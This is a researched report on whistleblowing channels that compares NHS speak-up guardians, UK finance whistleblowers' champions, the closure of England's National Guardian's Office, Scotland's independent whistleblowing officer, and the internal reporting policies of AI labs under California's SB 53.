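The share of positive answers to all four questions was at its lowest for five years in 2025. Most of the yearly changes are small, and Patient Safety Learning, a charity, describes the answers on clinical concerns as fairly consistent over the period. It also notes that 39.71 per cent of respondents, over 280,000 people, did not agree that they felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them. Some of them will have answered "neither agree nor disagree", so they were not necessarily afraid.

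More staff feel safe raising concerns than expect action on them, by almost 16 percentage points for clinical concerns and almost 13 for concerns in general. This difference, which the National Guardian's Office called the "action gap", is larger than any change in the answers over time. Francis found that staff stayed silent mainly out of fear or because they thought speaking up was futile, and futility now seems the more widespread reason. The share who feel secure raising clinical concerns is close to the 72 per cent who were confident of their safety in the 2013 survey that Francis used. The wording and weighting may differ, but there is no sign of a large improvement since guardians were introduced.

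None of the four survey questions mentions guardians, so the answers are much better evidence about the organisations where guardians work than about the guardians themselves. A nurse may feel secure because she has a good ward manager, and a porter may expect nothing to happen because nobody has mended a broken lift. About half of staff did not respond, and it is hard to guess whether they are more frightened than the rest or just busier.

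Ambulance services are the main exception to the decline. The share of their staff who felt safe to speak up about anything rose from 51.39 per cent in 2021 to 54.47 per cent in 2025. The National Guardian's Office's *Speaking up in healthcare* (2025) links an earlier part of this rise to a review of the whole ambulance sector and the targeted work that followed. Ambulance services still have the lowest figure of any type of NHS trust, while community services have the highest, at 69.80 per cent.

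### Groups that use guardians less

Doctors and dentists brought 6.1 per cent of cases in 2023/24 but made up 10.5 per cent of the workforce. Their share of cases had risen to 6.9 per cent by 2025/26. The national office described the low share as a possible concern, but Parkinson called that conclusion unsound because it ignores the other routes doctors have for raising concerns. His objection is reasonable, since a consultant can often speak to the medical director directly, though such access was not enough at the Countess of Chester. Doctors at the Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust have begun to use the guardians more often, which the guardians credit partly to having volunteers from several professions.

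Registered nurses and midwives brought 27.7 per cent of cases in 2025/26, administrative and clerical staff 20.1 per cent, and estates and ancillary staff, who include porters and cleaners, 3.7 per cent. In 9.1 per cent of cases the guardian did not record a profession. The office's published tables do not break cases down by ethnicity, type of contract or country of training, so they cannot show whether the workers who risk most by speaking up use guardians less.

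Other evidence suggests that some staff do hold back from speaking up. In a review published in March 2026, the National Guardian's Office found that 60.4 per cent of the temporary workers it heard from felt they had no voice in the NHS. Many feared that speaking up would lose them future shifts or placements. An employer can punish temporary workers without dismissing or disciplining them, by not offering them more work. The main staff survey also excludes people who work only temporary "bank" shifts, who are surveyed separately. An earlier review found that workers trained overseas faced barriers to speaking up such as insecure visas, racism and unfamiliar systems.

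Staff recruited from abroad were more likely than UK recruits to trust their organisation to act. Confidence that the organisation would act rose slightly among minority ethnic staff, from 54.5 per cent in 2023 to 55.2 per cent in 2024, but fell among white staff. It also fell among the "wider healthcare team", from 59.9 per cent in 2021 to 53.5 per cent in 2024. Long-serving staff were less confident than newer ones, which is perhaps the most worrying difference, because they have had the most time to see what happens to colleagues who speak up.

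### What happened to people who used a guardian

Guardians ask people who have spoken up whether they would do so again. The share who said yes fell from 85.3 per cent of 4,455 respondents in 2019/20 to 75.9 per cent of 10,387 in 2025/26. The share who said no hardly changed, from 2.6 to 2.8 per cent, but the share who did not know more than doubled, from 6.5 to 14.3 per cent.

A new records system introduced in April 2025 may explain some of the latest fall, although the figure had already dropped below 80 per cent by then. It was 74.1 per cent in the first half of 2025/26 and recovered to 80 per cent in the final quarter. The office said the first-half figure showed "sustained confidence", which was generous because it was lower than the figure for any earlier year.

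In both 2019/20 and 2025/26, the number of feedback responses was only about a quarter of the number of cases. The feedback probably misses people who left the organisation or gave up on the process. The question also covers the whole experience of speaking up, so a worker may think highly of the guardian but still be unsure about speaking up again.

The share of cases involving detriment fell from 5.1 per cent in 2017/18 to 2.9 per cent in 2025/26, but the number of such cases rose from 361 to a peak of 1,285 in 2023/24, then fell to 1,104 in 2025/26. In the foreword to the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), the health minister Zubir Ahmed called the detriment figure for 2024/25 particularly encouraging. The previous year, according to The Independent, officials had warned of a "persistent number" of cases in which workers feared being ostracised or overlooked.

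The 2.9 per cent covers only detriment that workers reported to a guardian, so it doesn't show that the other 97 in every 100 came to no harm. A worker punished after her first visit has good reason not to go back. The figure also includes people whose managers mistreated them before they met the guardian. A fall in the share could mean that employers are behaving better, or that fewer victims return to report what happened. To measure the risk properly, somebody would have to contact everyone who used a guardian, perhaps six and twelve months later, and ask the same questions each time.

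Figures from the charity Protect have the opposite bias, because most people don't call a legal advice line when their employer has treated them well and fixed the problem. In its *Impact Report 2025* (2026), 71 per cent of callers to its advice line, from all sectors, reported being victimised, bullied or pushed towards resignation. The true rate of detriment in the NHS is presumably between 2.9 and 71 per cent, a range too wide to help a nurse decide what to do.

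### Two readings of the same figures

The national office usually saw a rise in cases as good news. When cases rose by 32 per cent in 2019/20, Henrietta Hughes, then National Guardian, said more and more workers were using guardians to raise matters the health service could act on (*Record numbers of HCWs speak up about safety concerns*, Clinical Services Journal). Her successor credited the rise in 2023/24 to guardians' efforts to build trust and remove barriers. Ahmed saw the next year's rise as evidence of the network's growing value.

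Parkinson argued that case numbers are "too blunt a measure" of trust. Among NHS trusts that use his company's guardians, those that scored above average in the survey on whether staff have a voice that counts averaged 102 cases, while those below average had 166. Among all his company's clients, those the Care Quality Commission rated "good" averaged 97 cases and those rated "requires improvement" averaged 170. He concluded that high numbers are a sign of poor confidence, and that the NHS should aim for fewer cases and eventually fewer guardians.

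His evidence is suggestive but thin. The averages come from few organisations and do not account for their number of staff. The difference was only 8 per cent on the question closest to the guardian's work, whether staff feel safe to speak up about anything. The conclusion could also do harm if boards treated it as a target. According to Protect, the accounting researcher Kyle Welch, who studied nearly two million internal reports in the United States, said more reports are a good sign because a firm can easily reduce them by changing the hotline number and telling nobody. Some guardians in Jones and colleagues' study had done something similar by keeping quiet about the role.

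Confidence in the guardian and confidence in the employer can move in opposite directions, but both sides treat the count as a measure of confidence in general. In about half of the cases at Parkinson's company, people came to the guardian because someone had failed to listen to them or because they expected nobody would. They trusted the guardian enough to make contact, and they did so because they did not trust their managers. Growing use of guardians is therefore compatible with flat survey answers. Together they suggest that guardians have become better known and more used without persuading staff that organisations will act.

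The National Guardian's Office came close to accepting this. In March 2025 it wrote that confidence had plateaued, and warned that people who see no action will stop speaking up. Its *Speaking up annual data report published* (2025) lists both a record number of cases and declining confidence in organisations among the key findings. In 2025/26 the number of cases barely changed while results for all four survey questions fell, which supports neither the view that cases rise and fall with confidence nor the view that low confidence leads to more cases.

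Flat survey answers don't prove that guardians failed, either. Without guardians, the pandemic, staff shortages and strikes might have pushed confidence lower. Every NHS trust has a guardian, so researchers can't compare trusts with and without one.

### Surveys of finance staff

No published survey of finance staff reports a question about the whistleblowers' champion by name, so it is unknown whether employees know they have a champion, would approach one, or feel safer because of one. The available evidence is about speaking up in finance generally, before and after firms began appointing champions.

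Protect's *Silence in the City 2* (2020) examined the experience of 352 people from the finance sector who contacted its advice line between January 2017 and December 2019. Of these, 93 per cent had raised their concern inside the firm, up from 78 per cent in a similar study from 2012. The same proportion knew about their employer's whistleblowing policy. Thirty per cent had raised a concern a second time, up from 20 per cent in the earlier study. Protect counts the champion among the internal routes for raising concerns, along with line managers, directors and chief executives, but gives no separate figure for it.

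Employers' responses were much less encouraging. Seven in ten callers had been victimised, which Protect defined to include bullying, suspension, dismissal and resignation. A third said the firm had ignored the wrongdoing they reported. Of those who told their employer about the victimisation, 58 per cent said it took no action and 24 per cent said it rejected the complaint. HR Magazine's *Rise in whistleblower victimisation calls for review to legislation* compares these results with 2014 to 2016, mostly before the rules took effect. The share of callers who were victimised or disciplined rose from 22 to 31 per cent, while the share who resigned fell from 16 to 12 per cent.

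Protect concluded that many firms had treated the rules as a box-ticking exercise. That may be right, and it fits the gaps the FCA found in 2018. But these callers are no more typical than those of 2025, and the rise might reflect a change in who calls. The finance figure of seven in ten is more telling, because it is almost the same as the 71 per cent Protect reported in 2025 for callers from all sectors, and most sectors have no champions. This comparison is only a hint, since the years and perhaps the definitions differ, but it shows no sign that champions protect the people who get into trouble.

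The other main source is the Banking Standards Board, later renamed the Financial Services Culture Board, which surveyed ordinary employees at 47 organisations and received about 380,000 responses between 2016 and 2022. Firms took part voluntarily, so those least interested in their culture are probably missing.

The Financial Services Culture Board's 2018 survey covered questions that NHS case data cannot answer. It found that 24 per cent of employees had wanted to raise a concern in the previous 12 months. Of these, 63 per cent had spoken up, a quarter had not, and the rest preferred not to say. Among those who spoke up, 42 per cent felt that they were listened to and taken seriously, and 40 per cent did not. In a bank with 1,000 employees, this would mean 240 people with a concern, about 150 who raised it and about 63 who felt listened to and taken seriously.

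Employees who stayed silent most often feared that speaking up would be held against them or thought nothing would happen. About three-quarters of employees who were worried about harm to customers spoke up, and half of those who spoke up felt heard. Employees were least likely to speak up about discrimination, and only 28 per cent of those who did felt taken seriously.

The longer trend is mixed. In a 2022 survey by the Financial Services Culture Board (FSCB), answered by about 42,000 employees at 23 firms, 81 per cent felt comfortable challenging a decision by their manager, up from 74 per cent in 2016. The figure was 84 per cent among white British employees but 72 per cent among black employees. Fear of the consequences improved less. In 2018, over a quarter of employees said they would worry about negative consequences for themselves if they raised concerns. The Institute of Business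 Ethics' summary, *2021 FSCB Employee Survey* (2021), gives the figure as 23 per cent in 2020 and 26 per cent in 2021. Challenging a manager's decision in a meeting is also a much smaller risk than reporting that manager to a hotline.

The Culture Board noted that answers about leadership improved while the Senior Managers and Certification Regime was being introduced, but champions were a small part of that reform and the pandemic also changed many answers. The series ended when the board closed in 2023. Two other surveys are no substitute. In a 2021 poll of 2,005 people, described in Protect's *The public and whistleblowing*, YouGov asked whether workers knew how to raise a concern and whether their employer had a policy. In its *Whistleblowing qualitative assessment survey 2022*, the FCA asked people who had reported to it how it had dealt with them.

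Managers' attitudes give employees some reason for caution. In *Anonymous whistleblowing in UK financial services firms*, a survey by the law firm Freshfields, 61 per cent of managers thought it important to know a whistleblower's identity. Some no doubt want only to ask a follow-up question, but employees who remember that Barclays' chief executive tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower may not assume so.

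Another law firm, Withers, has suggested to the FCA a public, searchable register of champions to raise awareness of them, and says they should also have proper resources and training (*UK financial services and whistleblowing*). Without waiting for the FCA, a bank could name its champion on its website, as NHS providers must name their guardians, and ask its staff each year whether they know who the champion is.

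## Who checks the role from outside

A champion or guardian can do little if the whole organisation, including its board, decides to ignore a concern, so someone outside has to make the employer act. In finance, the regulators can investigate the firm and fine its managers. The NHS in England had a national office that supported guardians but could not give employers orders, and the government closed it in June 2026.

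### What the financial regulators can do

The FCA and PRA supervise all the firms that must have a champion, and workers can report to either regulator directly. The regulators can impose conditions on a firm and fine individuals, as they did after the Barclays case.

In the year to March 2022 the FCA received 1,041 reports containing 2,114 allegations. Typical subjects included firms' failure to follow the rules on internal whistleblowing. About a third of the cases the FCA reviewed and closed from January 2022 led to some action. The action could be enforcement, restrictions on the firm's business, a review by an outside expert or just a letter, so the figure doesn't show how often a report had serious consequences.

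In one case, several people told the FCA about failings in their firm's internal speak-up function. FCA supervisors were concerned that these were putting other staff off reporting. They set the firm a programme of repairs, which led to thorough reform of the function's governance, structure and leadership, and they kept monitoring it. The FCA does not name the firm or mention a champion. If the firm had one, that person had not fixed faults that staff could see, and the firm corrected them only after the regulator stepped in.

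The FCA cannot mediate or arbitrate employment disputes. The trader in the earlier example could get the FCA to look into the overvalued bonds, but it would not decide whether her bonus should be restored. The FCA also tries to hide from the firm that a whistleblower prompted its questions, so it may approach the subject indirectly. This protects the worker but slows the inquiry. The case also stays open until the firm has finished any changes the FCA requires.

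### How whistleblowers rated the FCA

In January 2022 the FCA surveyed 68 people who had recently reported to it, and 21 completed the questionnaire. Fifteen of them were "extremely or somewhat dissatisfied" with how it had handled their report, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *The FCA Pledges to Improve Its Whistleblowing Framework* (2023). Almost 40 per cent said they would be unlikely to report to the FCA again, or definitely would not. Thirteen had gone to the FCA because their firm had ignored an internal complaint, which means many of them felt ignored by both their firm and the FCA.

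Respondents' main complaint was that they could not tell whether the FCA had done anything. Eight of the nine who had received a final outcome were dissatisfied with it. Respondents were much happier about confidentiality, and only one thought the FCA had explained poorly how it would protect their identity.

The sample is tiny, the FCA's own whistleblowing team selected it, and people with a grievance may have been keener to reply. Respondents' belief that the FCA had not acted is weak evidence that it had not, because section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 restricts what the FCA can disclose of the information it gets from firms. A person whose report led to major reforms might therefore have received much the same uninformative reply as one whose report led nowhere. But workers decide whether to report again partly based on what they hear back, and the FCA accepted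 that its feedback had been too thin.

In May 2023 the FCA promised that when it closed a case, it would tell the whistleblower more about what it had done and why. It also promised a better web form, more training for the whistleblowing team and earlier follow-up questions. That September it began a six-month pilot in which supervisors recorded how they had assessed and resolved certain cases, and the FCA used their notes in its closing letters. It asked the recipients what they thought of this feedback. In *Information on whistle-blowers* (2024), a reply to a freedom of information request, it refused to release their answers because it thought publication would probably harm its regulatory work. It had not repeated the general survey by then either, so outsiders could not tell whether the changes had helped.

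The FCA has also had to examine its own chair's conduct. Two former employees who had raised concerns complained that Ashley Alder had not kept their identities confidential, because he forwarded their emails to colleagues. Lewis Silkin reports that Richard Lloyd, the FCA board's senior independent director, reviewed the matter in 2024. Lloyd concluded that Alder had not followed the policy to the letter, but had wanted the concerns acted on and had reasonably believed that his colleagues already knew the information. One of the whistleblowers told the Financial Times that the review contained errors. The FCA agreed to tighten its policy so that non-executives may share such messages only with suitable advisers who need to see them. Lloyd may well have been right, but he was judging the chair of his own board, whereas Barclays hired an outside law firm when it investigated Staley.

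### The National Guardian's Office

The NHS office had a much weaker position. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape* (2025) describes it as an independent, non-regulatory office within the Care Quality Commission. No law created it, although 2023 regulations set out its function without naming it. The Commission appointed the National Guardian and employed the office's 16 staff. NHS England provided about £1.27 million of the office's yearly budget of roughly £1.5 million. That was about £1,000 for each registered guardian.

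The office trained 300 to 400 new guardians a year and answered about 4,000 enquiries, mostly on routine matters such as training, contact details and data. It issued guidance and collected figures from guardians every quarter. It also carried out "speak up reviews" of a theme or an organisation, and usually published one a year. These reviews recommended improvements, but the office could not make an employer adopt them. Nor could it order a hospital to give its guardian more time, reopen an investigation or reverse detriment. But the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates patient safety incidents, can enter premises, seize material and compel staff to give evidence.

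The office could not penalise employers itself, so it depended on others to put pressure on them. The NHS Standard Contract required guardians to have the office's training. The office's data supported the Commission's inspections, and its annual report went before Parliament. An employer that ignored its guardian risked bad publicity or a more difficult inspection. When NHS England later asked for opinions on the reviews, many people supported the idea but felt the reviews had not yet had the intended effect.

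### How the government closed it

Dr Penny Dash examined the National Guardian's Office as one of six bodies in a review of patient safety, which the Health Secretary commissioned and the Department of Health and Social Care published on 7 July 2025. She concluded that the office duplicated employers' work, and that a separate National Guardian was no longer needed now that guardians were established. Employers would take responsibility for their guardians, and the Care Quality Commission would check that they did.

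The government had accepted the closure before her reasoning was published. Its 10 Year Health Plan came out just before the review, as Hunt noted in *HSJ hosts the Patient Safety Watch newsletter*. Protect quotes the plan as promising to align the National Guardian's work with other national "staff voice functions", which would make the distinct role unnecessary. In August the government and NHS England confirmed that employers would still need guardians under the 2026/27 contract, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Guardian role will remain part of NHS Standard* (2025). This settled a worry that the guardians would disappear along with the office.

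The consultation ran from January to 20 February 2026. NHS England's *Future of Freedom to Speak Up*, which set out the proposals, asked how to divide up the office's work, but not whether to close the office. A petition with only 38 signatures, *Protect Patient Safety and closure of the National Guardians Office*, complained that Dash had made her recommendation without asking guardians. *Supplementary written evidence submitted by Dr Penny Dash, Chair, NHS England* lists the National Guardian and her office among the contributors to the review. Both accounts could be true, since Dash could have consulted the National Guardian and her office without asking the 1,500 guardians.

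NHS England published the final decisions on 16 April. The office closed on 30 June, and the new arrangements began the next day.

| What the office provided | What replaced it |
|---|---|
| A public national register of guardians | The register closed. Employers publish their guardians' names and contact details on their own websites |
| Speak up reviews | These ended. NHS England will share themes from its data, its casework and its contact with guardians |
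| Quarterly figures from all guardians | NHS England collects figures from NHS trusts and from integrated care boards, which plan local services. It has paused collection from other organisations for 2026/27 |
| Foundation and refresher training | NHS England hosts free foundation training, and employers must ensure that new guardians finish it before they take cases. Any refresher modules it keeps will be optional |
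| Confidential one-to-one advice | Specialist staff at NHS England give this advice |
| Access to a national counselling and assistance programme | The Care Quality Commission will provide this until 31 December 2026, after which employers must arrange independent support |
| Support for guardians' networks | NHS England supports the networks and is reviewing their purpose. Attendance is optional |

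The consultation had some effect. The original proposal would have ended the national assistance programme without setting a later date. Guardians had little faith that local schemes would be confidential, and NHS England extended the programme to the end of the year.

The pause in data collection covers organisations other than NHS trusts, which produced only about a ninth of cases in 2025/26 but have most of the guardians. National figures will therefore include almost no information about hospices, general practices and private providers, where the role is newest. NHS England says these organisations should still keep their own figures and discuss them with their boards, but nobody will be able to compare them nationally.

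### Less duplication, less independence

The health minister Ashley Dalton told Parliament in July 2025 that the reforms would remove duplication and overlap, according to Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2025). The office and NHS England did have some overlap nationally, because both wrote guidance on speaking up. It is harder to see how the office duplicated employers' work, because a hospital cannot compare its own figures with everyone else's or give its guardian confidential advice about dealing with its own chief executive.

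A better argument for closure is that many employers still gave their guardians too little time and money after nine years of national guidance. According to the Department's review, 56 per cent of staff expected their organisation to act on a clinical concern in 2015, just before the office opened, and hardly more did in 2023. The share who felt secure raising one did rise by 3.5 percentage points. If boards are the obstacle, it makes sense to hold them responsible and send inspectors to check on them.

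Boards were already responsible, which weakens this argument. The reform gives them more duties, but whether they carry them out will depend largely on the Care Quality Commission, which, according to the same review, must rebuild public, professional and political confidence. Patient Safety Learning (2026) objects that inspections are infrequent, so a bad culture could go unnoticed for a long time. It also doubts that every employer will publish its guardian's details, because many NHS trusts failed to publish their safety incident response plans despite national guidance to do so. The Commission will check guardian arrangements at NHS trusts, but NHS England's plan does not yet explain who will check them elsewhere.

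Critics are most concerned about independence. The Health Service Journal (2026) reported experts' warnings that NHS England's takeover would have a "chilling effect" on staff who want to speak up. Patient Safety Learning thought NHS England would seem to be judging its own performance if it analysed the staff survey's results on speaking up. A guardian who wants advice because a chief executive has blocked a concern about unsafe staffing, for example, must now ring the body that oversees the chief executive's organisation. Some consultation respondents welcomed NHS England's greater authority, while others feared that guardians would hesitate to approach a regulator.

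NHS England has promised to keep its work supporting guardians suitably separate from its handling of whistleblowing cases, but its *Freedom to Speak Up* page shows that the same team does both jobs. NHS England is also due to become part of the Department of Health and Social Care, so guardians may soon take their problems to a government department.

The old office was not fully independent either, since the regulator employed its staff and NHS England paid most of its bills. But its separate name, its own National Guardian and its report to Parliament allowed it to criticise the health service publicly, as it did over falling confidence in 2025. A team inside NHS England will find that harder. The office had little formal power, so the greater loss from its closure is probably this public criticism and a confidential place for guardians to ask for help.

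It is too early to tell whether staff will speak up less. The new arrangements are three months old, and results from the first NHS Staff Survey since the closure will probably not appear until spring 2027. Even then, any change would be hard to attribute to the closure, because NHS England is being reorganised at the same time.

### Scotland's whistleblowing officer

Scotland took the idea of an independent national officer from Francis's review and put it into law. The Independent National Whistleblowing Officer (INWO), a role held by the Scottish Public Services Ombudsman, sets the whistleblowing procedure for NHS bodies and reviews cases they may have mishandled. The officer told the Thirlwall Inquiry that the Scottish Parliament approves the principles behind the procedure and that the law requires NHS bodies to follow it.

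The National Whistleblowing Standards took effect on 1 April 2021. An employer has 5 working days to settle a simple concern and 20 to investigate a complex one, and must explain any delay. A dissatisfied worker can then go to the Independent National Whistleblowing Officer (INWO). Under the INWO's *Independent external review* guidance, the officer can examine how the employer handled the concern, whether its decision was reasonable and how it treated the whistleblower. The officer can also investigate an employer's refusal to let someone use the procedure.

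Ministers appoint a whistleblowing champion to each Scottish health board, whereas a UK bank chooses its own. A health board that finds its champion awkward therefore cannot choose a more agreeable replacement. The work is similar to that of a champion in finance. At NHS NSS, which provides services to the rest of the Scottish NHS, the champion and the executive lead raised awareness of speaking up and oversaw the quarterly and annual reports.

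The main assessment of how boards use the system is the INWO's *Assurance on NHS Boards' Whistleblowing Reporting 2024-25*. Scottish boards, with a workforce of about 189,000, received 80 concerns that year, down from 106 in 2021–22. That is far fewer than the 38,158 cases that guardians in England recorded, but the Scottish total covers only concerns that qualify as whistleblowing. Five boards received none, including Healthcare Improvement Scotland, which has had none since the Standards began, though it has fewer than 600 staff.

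Boards upheld, at least in part, 37 of the 49 complex concerns they closed, which suggests that they did not dismiss them automatically. But these investigations took an average of 104 working days (about five months), up from 75 days in 2022–23, and only 12 per cent met the 20-day limit. Only 64 per cent of boards reported properly on what the people involved thought of the process. The assessment comes from the officer who designed the procedure and measures whether boards followed it, so it cannot show whether Scottish staff feel safer than English ones.

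Of the 181 cases the INWO closed in 2025–26, only 18 reached the final stage. Another 122 ended at the first stage, nearly all with advice, and 41 ended at the next, about half because they had arrived too early. Of the 18 that reached the final stage, the officer upheld ten in full and three in part, rejected two, and discontinued three that had been resolved. This success rate is high, but workers with strong evidence are presumably more likely to persist that far.

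One of the officer's earlier cases came from Dr Gray's Hospital in Elgin, where a worker had tried for several years to interest managers in the risks at one service before using the whistleblowing procedure in 2023. The officer upheld three complaints and criticised the service's long-term management and the health board's reply to the worker, according to The Press and Journal's *NHS Grampian mishandled whistleblower's patient safety concerns*. In Glasgow, maternity staff used the procedure in June 2024 to report unsafe staffing and delays of more than 48 hours in reaching the labour ward. The officer's findings came out in 2026, according to STV News' *Maternity staff at QEUH raised issues 'for years', whistleblower report shows*. Outside review can establish that a worker was right, but it may come long after patients needed the problem fixed.

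Suppose the nurse in the stalled night-staffing case worked in Scotland. She would have to give her name, because boards cannot formally investigate anonymous concerns under the Standards. If the hospital replied with the same misleading monthly average, she could ask the officer to review whether that was a reasonable answer. She could also complain about her four weekends in a row, which the Care Quality Commission could not take up in England. But if the hospital took the average time to investigate, she would wait five months before she could ask for that review.

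Protect wants the Care Quality Commission to adopt a similar model, with legal standards for speaking up and investigations when employers breach them. It also wants every NHS board in England to have a non-executive "Whistleblowers' Champion" who would oversee all the ways staff raise concerns, including those that don't go through a guardian. The investigations need not overwhelm the regulator, which had almost 3,000 staff in late 2024. NHS trusts in England have about eight times as many staff as the Scottish boards, so at Scotland's rate there would be roughly 150 full investigations a year.

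## What speak-up channels AI labs have now

An employee of an AI lab who thinks a model is dangerous can usually report it to a compliance team or through a hotline, much as a bank employee would. As far as public documents show, no leading lab has given one director the champion's responsibility or appointed anyone quite like a guardian. Of five large labs, only OpenAI and Anthropic have published a policy on raising concerns. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI keep theirs private, so outsiders know about them mostly from codes of conduct and questionnaires.

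### OpenAI's two procedures

OpenAI first published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after criticism of its non-disparagement agreements, which bar people from speaking ill of the company. That version had three pages, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that helps AI workers raise concerns. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, has 13 pages and applies to interns and contractors as well as employees.

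OpenAI sorts concerns into two kinds and handles them differently. One is misconduct, which includes fraud, harassment and intentional breaches of the company's AI policies. Staff can report it to their manager, to human resources, to the legal or compliance team, or through the Integrity Line, a hotline that OpenAI opened in April 2024. The hotline accepts anonymous reports and lets investigators reply without learning the sender's name. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and to give an update within 30 days, unless there are extenuating circumstances. After some cases, such as those about harassment or retaliation, it may contact the person who made the report 30 to 45 days later to ask whether anyone has retaliated.

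OpenAI defines an "AI Safety Concern" as any good-faith worry that its technology could harm customers, other people or society. It prefers staff to discuss these concerns during normal research and product launch work, but they can go to the compliance team or the Integrity Line at any time. The compliance team consults experts and may conclude that the right people are already dealing with the matter. Otherwise it may escalate the concern to senior leadership, an internal Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. The compliance team tells the person when the review has ended, but the procedure has none of the deadlines OpenAI sets for misconduct reports and no later check for retaliation.

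There is a sensible reason to treat safety differently, which is that competent researchers often disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release, and an investigator who is good at finding fraud can't settle that. But much now depends on how the compliance team classifies a report. Suppose a researcher discovers and reports that managers cut a test for dangerous hacking abilities from two weeks to three days before a launch. If the managers knowingly broke the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published rules for managing severe risks, her report may count as one of misconduct, and she should hear something within a month. But OpenAI also lists noncompliance with that framework first among its examples of an AI Safety Concern, so she may hear nothing until the review is over.

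No named director is responsible for any of this. The compliance team decides whether to report serious misconduct to the board's Audit Committee and serious safety concerns to the Safety and Security Committee. The Safety Advisory Group is a weak substitute, because executives can override it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a non-profit grades AI companies' safety practices, recommends removing that power.

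OpenAI staff may also report concerns to an outside authority, such as California's Attorney General, without telling the company first, just as bank staff may report to the FCA or PRA. Going to a journalist is much riskier, because OpenAI's confidentiality agreements still bar current and former employees from revealing trade secrets except in a legally protected disclosure.

### Anthropic's narrower policy

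Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a whistleblowing policy but kept it private when the Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed labs late that year. By the end of January 2026, it had published one. It released the current version to staff in February and posted it publicly on 24 March.

This policy covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published commitments on catastrophic risk. AIWI notes that the reporting policy is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy, because Anthropic handles other misconduct under unpublished documents. A researcher who believed that Anthropic had kept all its commitments and still released a dangerous model would have no breach to report.

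Anthropic can also change what counts as a breach by revising its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it issued five versions between February and July 2026. Staff would find it hard to report the company for breaking a commitment it has withdrawn. OpenAI's definition of a safety concern is much broader and doesn't require a broken commitment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, now in version 3.4 of 8 July 2026, contains the main guarantees for people who report. Staff can report anonymously or by name and can choose who receives the report, including the Responsible Scaling Officer, who implements the policy, and at least one executive the officer does not manage. This matters because the officer also approves decisions to develop and release models, so a report of a breach may well concern the officer's own work. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must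 be a board member.

Anthropic promises to investigate promptly and record its findings. It updates the board every quarter on all reports of possible breaches, including those it could not substantiate. If it substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may also tell the public. Directors can therefore learn about a complaint that executives rejected. OpenAI's policy does not ensure this. But Anthropic has not made one director responsible for asking why executives rejected a complaint, and it does not promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy to tell the employee the outcome.

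Under the March update, employees can also ask informally whether something might break the policy. This resembles the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards' idea of letting bank staff voice discomfort without alleging wrongdoing. On its page about voluntary commitments, Anthropic lists two more internal routes: a forum for suggesting safety improvements and an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services. The researcher could use the forum to raise the worry about a dangerous model that met every commitment, but the suggestion would presumably not reach the board each quarter.

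### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind had no public speak-up policy of its own when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Google's code of conduct lists ways for employees and contractors to raise concerns and prohibits retaliation. Based on further detail in Google's survey answers, the institute credited it with a separate route for complaints about senior executives and some form of appeal. It gave Google no credit for anonymous two-way contact. Job applicants and outside experts cannot read the internal policies behind these answers, though staff may be able to.

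Meta's code of conduct refers to a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy" that is available only to the people it covers. Meta publishes its harassment policy and has a reporting line. It told the institute that it was developing a procedure for concerns about catastrophic risk and breaches of its own AI safety framework, and that employees would be able to report anonymously. All these reports would ultimately go to Meta's internal governance function, its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. No board member is on that list, and the Chief AI Officer is presumably responsible for the models that employees would be complaining about. Unless Meta makes an exception, a report could go to the person it accuses, as happened at Barclays.

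xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has disclosed least. It has stated that its employees have whistleblower protections that let them warn government agencies of imminent threats to public safety. In the 2025 survey it said it had a non-public policy and described some of it, including who oversees the function. It did not answer the 2026 survey.

None of the five labs is known to publish how many reports it receives or what happens to them. Karl Koch, who helps to lead AIWI, calls publishing this information "Level 2 transparency" in *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI. The Future of Life Institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens among the large companies that publish whistleblowing statistics every year. A count of cases is hard to interpret, as the guardians' figures show, but without one, outsiders can't tell whether anyone uses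 these channels.

### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It requires every "large frontier developer" to provide "a reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. The developer must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and on what it has done in response. It must also share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom the employee has accused.

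In one respect, this law gives directors more than a bank's champion gets, since the champion is guaranteed only an annual report. But the law does not require any particular director to act on the disclosures, so each may assume that another is doing so. The champion role was meant to solve this problem. Directors who read the disclosures themselves might also guess who wrote one, especially if few people work on the risk in question.

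The internal process only has to be open to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models but has no safety duties may not qualify. Contractors don't qualify, because legislators removed them from the whistleblower protections, according to a bill analysis on the California Legislature's website. NHS guardians have no such limit on who can use them, and AIWI praised OpenAI for placing no such limit on its hotline.

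The employee must also believe in good faith that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk must come from the model doing one of a few listed things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Most concerns that guardians hear, such as bad behaviour by colleagues, would fall far short of this. So would many early warnings about AI, because a researcher who notices something odd in a test often can't yet say how much harm it might cause.

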